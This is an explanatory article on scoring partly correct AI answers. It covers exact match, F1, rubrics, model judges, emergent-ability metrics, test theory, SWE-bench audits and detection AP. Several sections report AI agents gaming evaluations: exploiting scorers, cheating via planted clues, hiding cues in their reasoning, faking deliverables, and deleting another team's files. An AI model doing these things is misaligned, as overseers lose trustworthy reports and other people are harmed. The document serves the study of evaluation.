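# Partial credit in AI evaluation: scoring partly correct answers, long texts and agent tasks, and how such scores are gamed

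## How answers are scored and what counts as gaming

An evaluation of an AI system consists of questions or tasks, the system's responses, and a scoring rule that turns each response into a number. Scoring is easy when a response is completely right or wrong, but many responses are only partly right. A summary may contain nine true statements and one fabricated one. An agent (a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line) may finish four of five steps and then stop. Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for such work, and evaluators disagree about when to give it and how to calculate it. Developers also train models on these scores, and training strengthens whatever raises the score, including habits that don't improve the answers.

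### The choices inside a score

Anyone who writes a scoring rule makes three choices, often without noticing that they are separate.

The first choice in scoring an answer is what to compare. It can be the whole answer, a region of an image, a claim (a single checkable statement extracted from a longer text), a criterion on a marking list or, for an agent, the final state of the files and accounts it worked on. The second choice is how to test for a match. Two strings may have to be identical, or a number may have to fall within a tolerance. A box around an object in a photograph may have to overlap the reference box by some minimum, usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A person or a language model may also read the answer and judge it. The third choice is aggregation, the rule that combines the separate verdicts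 into one score. It can be an average, a weighted sum, a requirement that every check pass, or a deduction for mistakes.

The crudest scoring method is exact match. The evaluator ignores minor differences, such as capitals and punctuation, and awards 1 if the whole answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "canberra." earns 1 and "The capital is Canberra" earns 0, although both are correct.

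Exact match is one form of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives full credit for complete success and none for anything less. In *CheatBench*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's test of cheating by AI agents, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) told agents to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle by eye, with one point for the exact number and no credit for a close answer. The puzzles had roughly 900 to 1,100 pieces, so under the stated rule an agent that was off by one got zero points, the same as an agent that wrote nothing.

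Precision and recall suit answers with several parts. Suppose a mailbox holds ten spam messages, and a filter flags eight messages, six of which are spam. Precision is the share of the system's output that is right, here 6/8. Recall is the share of the wanted items that the system found, here 6/10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. A filter that flags only one message, correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/10, so its F1 is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55.

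Evaluators often score answers that have no single correct wording with a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry different weights. A rubric for a letter of complaint to an airline might give 5 points for stating the flight and the loss, 3 for asking for a specific amount and 2 for a civil tone. A rude letter that meets the other two criteria earns 8 out of 10.

At scale, a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, usually decides questions such as whether the tone is civil. A model judge can accept "The capital is Canberra" where exact match would reject it, but it can also be wrong. Phan and colleagues say the reliability of such judges depends on the ability of the judging model, the quality of the rubric, and resistance to prompt injection, meaning text inside a submission that the judge treats as an instruction. The weak points of graders written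 as code are mainly test coverage and input checking.

### One response, several scores

The reference answer to "Which are the four largest moons of Jupiter?" contains four facts: Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. If a system answers "Io, Europa, Ganymede and Titan", three names are right and one is wrong, because Titan is a moon of Saturn.

The same response scores between 0 and 3/4 depending on the rule. Exact match gives it 0. Recall is 3/4 because the system found three of the four facts, and precision is also 3/4 because three of the four names it gave are right. A rule that subtracts a point for each error gives it 3 − 1 = 2 points out of 4.

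Other responses to the same question pull the rules further apart:

| Response | Exact match | Recall | Precision | F1 | One point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Io, Europa, Ganymede, Titan | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 2/4 |
| Io, Europa, Ganymede | 0 | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 | 3/4 |
| Ganymede | 0 | 1/4 | 1/1 | 0.40 | 1/4 |
| All four correct names, plus Titan, Rhea, Triton and Charon | 0 | 4/4 | 4/8 | 0.67 | 0/4 |

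Someone printing an astronomy poster would rather have three correct names and a gap than three correct names and Titan. Exact match and recall score those two responses equally, while the other three rules score the one with the gap higher. Recall alone ranks the list of eight highest, though that list is close to useless to a person who doesn't already know the answer. The right rule depends on what the answer is for, but evaluators usually have to choose a rule long before anyone knows that.

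### Three kinds of gaming

Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality the evaluator wants to measure, whether the system does so intentionally or as a result of training. Reward hacking is gaming by a model trained or instructed to get a high score.

The list of eight moons shows how a system can exploit the scoring rule. A system that knows three of the moons and is unsure of the fourth can name every candidate it can think of and raise its recall from 3/4 to 4/4. If the score is precision, it can name only Ganymede and get full marks. In both cases the grader judges every name correctly, and the system gains points because of what the rule counts and leaves out. The same thing happens in training, where a system can add a true disclaimer just to earn points. Phan and colleagues cite a training run that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rolled back after agents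 had learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers.

A system can also score well by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, compare this to a student whose professor has strong and sometimes mistaken opinions, and who learns to write what the professor wants to hear. They describe experiments at the company Scale AI that recreated this situation. The prompts contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and the training rewarded the cued answer even when it was incorrect. The models learned to choose the cued answer and wrote reasoning to justify it without mentioning the cue. Something similar can happen in professional work. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, gave the example of an agent that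 has to deliver a 3D rendering and might fake one with an image generator. A judge who looks only at the picture could think the job was done.

If a partial-credit rubric has eight criteria, a system can earn points on each, and the judge can score any of them wrongly. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the judge makes only one decision, but an error in it changes the entire score.

The remaining kind is tampering with the scoring machinery. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the research group METR, which tests new models, reports that AI systems exploit faults in the scoring code or subvert the set-up of a task instead of solving the problem. Partial credit doesn't prevent this, because a system that controls its own score gets full marks under any rule. It also doesn't prevent what the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination, in which an agent gets answers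 from information the evaluator never meant it to have. A copied answer is correct, so every rule in the table above would give it full marks.

### How often agents game their tests

CheatBench, published in September 2026, tests nine agents in ten categories, including mathematical research, protein design, board games and office work. In a typical environment, the assignment makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but a planted clue leads to material that would let it skip that work. A judge labels each episode by whether the agent tried to cheat, so failed attempts count and several attempts in one episode count once. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the ten category rates. Phan and colleagues report the lowest rate, 11.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the highest, 77.9%, for xAI's Grok 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 47% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 75%.

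These percentages are themselves scores, and they depend on choices about how to score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of zero in five of the ten categories and 62% in mathematical research, so a single category accounts for more than half of its overall figure. Nine categories use yes-or-no labels. The tenth, sycophancy, uses a graded score that measures how far a model's probability estimate moves toward the user's opinion, as a share of the distance it could have moved. If an estimate goes from 60% to 70% because the user expects the event to happen, it has moved a quarter of the way to 100%.

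The rates also depend heavily on the wording of the assignment. GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 47.4% to 4.2% when the prompt ended with an instruction to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse, rising from 74.9% to 79.6%. The agent software matters too. On the nine categories other than sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when the researchers replaced Meta's own agent software with a general-purpose program. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

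The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan also carries out private evaluations for AI developers, but states that it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control over them (Gray Swan, 2026). One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking in 20 models as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

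Several models appear in both tests. Claude Opus 5.5 does far better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in each, but the order of those two differs between the tests. GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 47% on CheatBench, yet Gray Swan lists it among the models with the lowest rates, which range from 0.7% to 9.5%. The drop from that 47% to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore poor evidence of progress between releases. The older model's own results on the two tests differ by most of that gap, and adding one sentence lowered its rate on CheatBench itself to 4.2%.

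Neither set of rates isolates the gaming that partial credit can encourage or prevent. Gray Swan's test covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using. That has little to do with how partly correct answers are scored. Most CheatBench categories depend on whether the agent sought out reference material. The most relevant CheatBench task is a drawing competition in which the planted material is a hidden rubric with five weighted criteria, so an agent that opens it learns exactly what is supposed to earn points. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of those episodes, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude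 Opus 5.5 in none.

The jigsaw task provides limited evidence against the idea that strict scoring keeps agents honest. Its stated rule was all-or-nothing, and six of the nine agents still cheated in every episode. However, the judge also counted the use of forbidden code as cheating, the checker secretly rejected the true count so that honest work could never pass, and Phan and colleagues ran no version with partial credit for comparison.

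The figures both undercount and overcount gaming. A model that pads a list to gain recall breaks no rule of the assignment, and CheatBench's criteria don't count this as cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating a little differently, as going outside what a task allows, or breaking a stated rule, to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and that all five cheated. Its examples range from looking up answers online to plain guessing, and a scoring rule can change how much a model gains by guessing.

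Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. The institute found that stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues found lower rates of cheating in two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because those models came across fewer of the planted clues. They also distrust tests that use impossible tasks, because an agent may reasonably conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it. They reran a chess test with its original prompt, which asked for a win against the best chess programs, and in 90% of games GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine that was accessible in the test environment. It did so in 15% of games when one sentence of the prompt was changed to ask about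 its ability against other players.

### Four positions on partial credit

Evaluators score partly correct responses in four main ways. Some count only complete success, reasoning that a nearly finished job is often useless and that a single strict test leaves fewer points to pick up along the way. Others credit any answer that overlaps the reference by more than a set threshold, as computer vision researchers do with boxes drawn around objects. A third group divides the task into weighted criteria and adds up the weights of those the response meets, so the score reflects how much of the work was done. A fourth group deducts points for wrong answers, so a system does best by reporting what it believes and leaving a gap where it does not know.

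## The case for counting only complete success

The argument for all-or-nothing scoring starts from tasks that have no value until they are finished. If a payroll program calculates every salary correctly but pays the wrong accounts, its owner would probably rather it had done nothing. A score that rose with each completed step would still give the program credit for the calculations.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming agents, gives no partial credit on its 500 problems, which come from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the project's developers solved it, and has to change that code without seeing the tests. One group of tests fails on the old code and passes if the change solves the problem. A second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which according to OpenAI's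 *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* means that the edit "has not inadvertently broken unrelated sections of the codebase". The agent gets credit only if both groups pass. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, also requires new features to work and old ones to keep working. Outside programming, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, class the scoring of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests of expert knowledge, as binary.

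The second group of tests can also make an average misleading, because an agent that changes nothing passes all of them. Suppose a problem comes with 2 tests for the bug and 48 for everything else. If the score were the share of tests passed, an agent that submitted no change would get 96%, and an agent that fixed the bug but broke three other functions could get 94%. The strict rule gives both of them zero. An evaluator could average only the two bug tests, but would then have to decide how many points to deduct for a newly broken function.

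Strict scores are also easy to read. A pass rate of 60% means that the agent passed six tasks in ten. An average partial score of 60% could mean the same thing, or that the agent got a little over halfway through every task and finished none. METR's *Research Update* says that automatic tests are "re-usable, run quickly, and do not require human intervention". Those advantages don't depend on requiring every test to pass, but that requirement does save the evaluator from having to assign weights. Counting only complete success encourages guessing on exam questions, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, but a guess is far less likely to pass a full set of software tests than to be right on a question with four options.

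### Progress that a strict score hides

Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps in order and stops at its first failure. If it succeeds at each step it attempts with probability p, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰. It completes at least k steps with probability pᵏ, so the average share of the task it completes is (p + p² + … + p¹⁰) ÷ 10.

| Success per step | Full success | Mean progress |
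|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.227 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 0.357 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.586 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.762 |

A developer who raises the reliability of each step from 0.5 to 0.7 more than doubles how far the agent usually gets. Under strict scoring, the same improvement raises the agent's score from 0.1% to 2.8%, which is easy to miss. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the weaker agent would finish none about nine times out of ten, and in those cases an evaluator couldn't tell it from an agent that can't complete the first step. Giving credit at checkpoints would distinguish the two.

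However, the strict score is insensitive only at the bottom of the table. Between 0.8 and 0.9 the two measures rise by almost the same amount, and between 0.9 and 0.95 full success rises faster than mean progress. So the complaint that all-or-nothing scoring hides progress applies only to tasks that are much too hard for the systems under test. The example assumes that agents never recover from a mistake and that all steps are equally difficult, but real tasks will often violate both assumptions.

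### The dispute over sudden abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a debate about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that large models had and small ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. The reports mattered for safety because a dangerous skill might appear with as little warning.

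In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that researchers' choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. A language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens matches the reference exactly with probability about pᴸ, which is the ten-step formula with L steps. If the evaluator counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. A family of models whose p improves smoothly with size can therefore score near zero on exact match across a wide range of sizes, then improve sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered the formula as an approximation, acknowledging that errors on different tokens aren't really independent.

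They checked it on arithmetic, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved steadily with model size. They also kept exact match but generated more test questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, though they succeeded too rarely for the smaller test to show it.

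Schaeffer and colleagues found further support for the argument in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Over 92% of the abilities labelled as emergent there appeared under two metrics, exact match and a right-or-wrong grade for multiple-choice questions. To produce a jump deliberately, they also trained networks to compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to have acquired the ability suddenly.

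They did not claim that every sudden ability was an illusion, and later work found jumps that remain under a smoother metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On four of their 12 tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, models performed no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The turning point remained when they repeated the analysis on MMLU and a Chinese exam with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, added up over the options).

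Their Brier results also show that graded scores need a no-skill baseline as much as strict scores do. The models' Brier scores improved before the turning point, but they hadn't yet beaten 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the score of a system that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25%. Early in training, the models had only become less confident in wrong answers. Du and colleagues reasonably declined to call this progress on the exam, although it resembles the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues had described.

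Some of the remaining jumps seem to depend on luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed that sets a model's starting point and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. The chance of landing in the successful group rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden leap. The two groups persisted when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the model's worst token. They found a similar split on MMLU after partly resetting a small existing model 80 times and retraining it on a mixture containing 10% exam material. One group scored near zero because it had never learned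 to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. Partly resetting a model takes less compute than training it again from scratch but only approximates it, so this is weaker evidence about how large models behave.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model can give more probability to the right answer than before and still get the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more.

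The literature has settled somewhere in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that metrics explain some of the reported leaps in ability, but it also cites sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. Because a strict score can create the appearance of a leap, a leap on that score alone doesn't show whether the ability itself changed suddenly. Anyone forecasting abilities should therefore keep a graded score as well.

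### How much a pass or a fail reveals

A task that every system fails, or that every system passes, can't show which system is better. Test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with exams, quantifies this by placing the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty on one scale and treating the chance of a pass as an S-shaped function of the distance between them. In the simplest version, a task that a system passes with probability P contributes P(1 − P) units of information about that system's ability, and more information means a more precise estimate. The contribution is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.01 at P = 0.99 or P = 0.01, so an evaluator needs around 25 of these very easy or very hard tasks to get as much information as from one task that the system passes half the time.

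Test theorists have models that extract more information from answers with several grades. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model of 1969 gives each mark its own difficulty threshold. The chance of getting at least k marks is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ))), where θ is the test-taker's ability, bₖ is the threshold for mark k and a measures how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Geoff Masters's partial credit model of 1982 instead compares neighbouring marks, setting the log-odds of getting k marks rather than k − 1 equal to θ − δₖ, where δₖ is the difficulty of that step. A later step can therefore be easier than an earlier one, as when a student struggles to set up an equation but then solves it easily.

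Recording partial marks can add much more information about weak systems than about strong ones. For example, a task worth three marks under Samejima's model might have thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, with a = 1. A weak system with an ability of −2 then has a 50% chance of at least one mark and a 1.8% chance of all three. Recording only whether it got full marks gives 0.018 units of information, while recording the actual mark gives 0.27, about fifteen times as much. For a strong system with an ability of 2, which gets full marks half the time, the figures are 0.25 and 0.27. For a system that nearly always gets full marks, the lower marks add practically nothing, and only harder tasks help measure its ability.

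Partial credit is therefore most useful for comparing systems that nearly always fail. An evaluator comparing the leading systems on tasks they finish about half the time loses very little information by counting only complete success. The calculation also assumes that the lower marks measure the same ability as the full mark. If systems can earn the first mark through padding or a lucky format, the extra information from partial credit reflects something other than that ability.

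Meta's benchmark GIM applies this kind of theory to current AI models. It has 820 problems, and for 528 of them experts broke the ideal answer into separate criteria, typically six. Five model judges score the answers between 0 and 1. Patel and colleagues then fit a model descended from Samejima's 1973 extension of the theory to continuous scores. It estimates the ability of each system, the difficulty of each problem, how well each problem separates stronger systems from weaker ones, and the leniency of each judge. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, and the fitted model corrects for that. It also treats a crashed run as missing instead of as a zero. GPT 5.4 at its highest reasoning setting failed to return a usable answer in 2.3% of cases, which put its plain average below that of a lower setting, but the fitted model ranked the highest setting above the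 lower one.

GIM gives partial marks, but its estimates of ability favour complete answers more than the raw marks do. Before fitting the model, Patel and colleagues shrink each score slightly away from 0 and 1 and take the logarithm of its odds. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, a score of 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and a perfect score becomes about 6.9. On a given problem, going from 0.9 to 1 raises the estimate of ability more than twice as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9. The formula also multiplies each mark by the judge's stated confidence, so an answer that meets every criterion scores below 1 if the judge is unsure about any of them.

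### Passing the tests with unfinished work

The case for strict scoring depends on a pass meaning that the work is done. METR checked this in August 2025 with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the original developers' tests. Its solutions passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand for errors in the core function, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other problems that make code hard to maintain. They judged a solution unfit to merge into the project's main code if it had even one serious fault, and all 15 were unfit.

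The finding that no passing solution was ready to merge is weak evidence because only four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing solutions were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. The problems found in the four solutions are more informative than the count. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had gaps in the documentation, three had formatting errors, and one had a mistake in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four usable, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work, but called these estimates very rough.

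A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told which changes came from AI. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. Adjusted for that approval rate, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some changes were rejected for style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

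Strictness alone doesn't explain the gap. METR tried a more lenient rule, under which a change succeeded if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the models still scored about half of what the automatic tests had given them. The maintainers were looking at qualities that the tests don't measure, so no way of combining test results can recover them. The human-written changes do support graded judgments, however, because the yes-or-no vote counted small differences of taste as complete failures. Maintainers rejected about a third of these changes, yet rated them 90% complete on average.

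METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ in size for the systems of late 2026. The incentive to neglect whatever the tests don't measure is likely to last longer. A model trained only to pass tests gets no reward for documentation or readable code, and a solution that barely passes is rewarded as much as an excellent one.

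### Correct work that fails

Strict scoring also magnifies faults in the test. Exact match can reject a correct answer over a harmless difference in wording, so GIM's graders, for example, have instructions to accept 0.5 where the reference says ½. Similarly, a software test can reject correct code because it accepts only one particular solution. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

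The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that enforced details the description never mentioned. One problem from the code-checking tool pylint asks for better handling of type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developers invented while writing their own fix, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% of problems had tests for features the description didn't ask for. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of the three bugs tested. Credit for each test passed would help an agent that fixed only the described bug. It wouldn't help the pylint solution, because the failed import stops every test in the file from running.

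The 59.4% figure applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The flawed ones number 82, or about 16% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated for the benchmark. METR's maintainers, by contrast, found a wrongly rejected solution in only one of the 27 issues they checked for this. The two results don't contradict each other, because the samples differ a great deal and METR's was small and came from three projects. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible, an agent that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%.

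Some agents do pass the flawed problems because they remember details of the solutions, which weakens the claim that a strict test is hard to game. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. When a test requires an unstated detail, a model that has seen the answer gets full credit, while one that solves the problem independently gets none. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

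It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a second audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated analysis with a final check by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Many of the faults were familiar, but this time the auditors also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share found by the automated analysis.

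The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 of the 80.3 points. At least ten points must then come from tasks where a pass doesn't reliably show that the agent solved the problem it was given.

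## The case for overlap thresholds

Two careful people who draw a box around the same dog in a photograph will rarely choose the same pixels. If evaluators required an exact match, almost every good box would fail, but if they accepted any overlap, a box that touched only the dog's tail would pass. Computer vision researchers therefore set a minimum overlap between these extremes.

Object detection benchmarks usually measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a photograph is 200 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the object in it is 40 wide and 50 high. A detector that always draws its box around the entire photograph covers all 2,000 pixels of the object, so its recall, counted in pixels, is perfect. But the two boxes together cover 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is only 0.10. A detector that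 marks a single pixel inside the object has perfect precision and an IoU of 1/2,000. Surplus area makes the denominator larger and missed area makes the numerator smaller, so a detector can't gain by drawing its box too large or too small.

Suppose the detector draws a box of the right size but places it 8 pixels too far along the 40-pixel side. The boxes share 32 × 50 = 1,600 pixels and together cover 2,400, which gives an IoU of 0.67. PASCAL VOC, an image recognition competition, used a threshold of 0.5, so this box would count as a full match. COCO, a later collection of everyday photographs, averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and the box would match at the lowest four. The box could be off by up to 13 pixels and still match at a threshold of 0.5, but by only one pixel at 0.95.

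A threshold also denies credit to some systems with no skill. If evaluators averaged the IoU instead, the detector that boxes the entire photograph would score 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, it scores zero. However, this protection depends on the size of the objects. If the object measured 160 by 80 pixels, the same box would have an IoU of 0.64 and count as a match. Evaluators can tell whether their threshold excludes such a detector only by running it as a no-skill baseline on their own data.

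A box is also a crude outline of most objects. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) shows a detection that passes at an overlap threshold of 0.5 although it covers only 16% of an aeroplane's pixels. This can happen because the evaluator compares the predicted box with the labelled one, and much of a box around an aeroplane is background.

### From matches to average precision

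A detector usually gives each box a label, such as "dog", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Average precision (AP) combines the matches for one category into a single score:

1. The evaluator sorts all boxes with that label by confidence.
2. Starting at the top, the evaluator matches each box to the object it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches the threshold and no earlier box has claimed that object. Any other box is a false positive, including a second box around the same dog.
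3. After each box, the evaluator calculates precision and recall for the list so far. Recall can only rise, while precision goes up and down.
4. To smooth the curve, the evaluator takes, at each level of recall, the highest precision reached at that level or beyond it.
5. AP is the average of these values over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, with a zero for every level the detector never reached.

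COCO measures precision at 101 levels of recall, then averages over all categories and all ten thresholds. Researchers often call the result mAP, for mean average precision.

Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond mAP*, give an example with ten objects and ten predicted boxes, nine of which are correct. If the wrong box has the highest confidence, precision starts at 0 and climbs to 0.9 by the end of the list. Smoothing raises it to 0.9 everywhere up to a recall of 0.9, so AP is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the wrong box has the lowest confidence, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, and AP is 0.90. This difference makes sense because a high-confidence mistake is worse than a low-confidence one. But a detector that left out the wrong box would also get 0.90, and so would one that added a thousand more wrong boxes at the bottom of the list.

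The threshold also hides differences between correct boxes. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, point out that a box barely over the threshold counts as much as a perfect one. As a result, researchers who developed methods for drawing tighter boxes have struggled to show the improvement in numbers. COCO's ten thresholds help somewhat, but they still form a coarse scale. A box with an IoU of 0.66 matches at the same four thresholds as one with 0.69.

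### Extra boxes that cost nothing

A detector can raise its AP by guessing more, because false positives at the bottom of the list don't lower the score and an occasional correct guess there raises it. Jena and colleagues call this hedging. In one of their examples, a detector draws four boxes for four objects and gets the last one wrong, for an AP of 0.75. It then adds eight slightly shifted copies of its boxes, and the fourth copy matches the missing object. At that point four of eight boxes are right, so the last quarter of the recall range gets a precision of 0.5. AP rises to 0.875, even though the other seven copies are wrong.

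Real detectors do this too. Many produce several overlapping candidates for each object, then run a clean-up step that deletes all but the most confident. A softer version only lowers the confidence of the duplicates, so many stay in the output. When Jena and colleagues compared the two versions on one model, the softer one added five correct detections and 286 false ones, and AP did not fall. With another detector, a different clean-up method raised AP for aeroplanes by one point and tripled the number of false positives.

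The developers of DETR reported a similar gain. Their detector makes 100 proposals for every image, and whenever its most likely label for a proposal was "background", they replaced it with the next most likely label. AP rose by two points, though the altered detector in effect reports 100 objects in every photograph. Jena and colleagues describe such design choices as inadvertent. Researchers kept whatever raised AP, and that was enough to produce gaming even though nobody had trained a model on the score.

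In defence of AP, the extra boxes carry low confidence, and a user can set a cut-off and ignore them. AP summarizes a detector's performance at every possible cut-off, so it arguably shouldn't fall because of boxes that a sensible user would never see. But AP doesn't help the user choose a cut-off, because it is always highest with none. Hall and colleagues lowered the cut-off on one strong detector from 0.5 to 0.05, and its mAP rose from 37.4% to 39.0%. By their own matching method, the detector found 5,399 more objects but made about 110,000 more false detections, roughly 20 for each new object, which would leave a robot that has to act on those detections worse off.

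They also tested the score with artificial detectors. In one test, the detector drew more and more perfect boxes around the only object in a single image, all with 100% confidence. The mAP stayed at 100% however many duplicates it drew, because recall was already complete after the first box. Across the 5,000 COCO validation images, where the duplicates came between correct detections of different objects, the score fell, but less than it should have. It fell least on a subset of 100 images. With few objects, the curve has few measured levels of recall, and smoothing hides a larger share of the errors between them.

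Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, found that a detector can also gain points by leaving out good boxes. LVIS, a data set with 1,203 categories, counts only 300 boxes per image to keep the evaluation manageable. For example, a detector limited to two boxes might have found two people with certainty and one bicycle with 80% confidence. Submitting both people gives an AP of 1 for people and 0 for bicycles, an average of 0.50. Submitting one person and the bicycle gives an AP of 0.5 for people and an expected 0.8 for bicycles, an average of 0.65.

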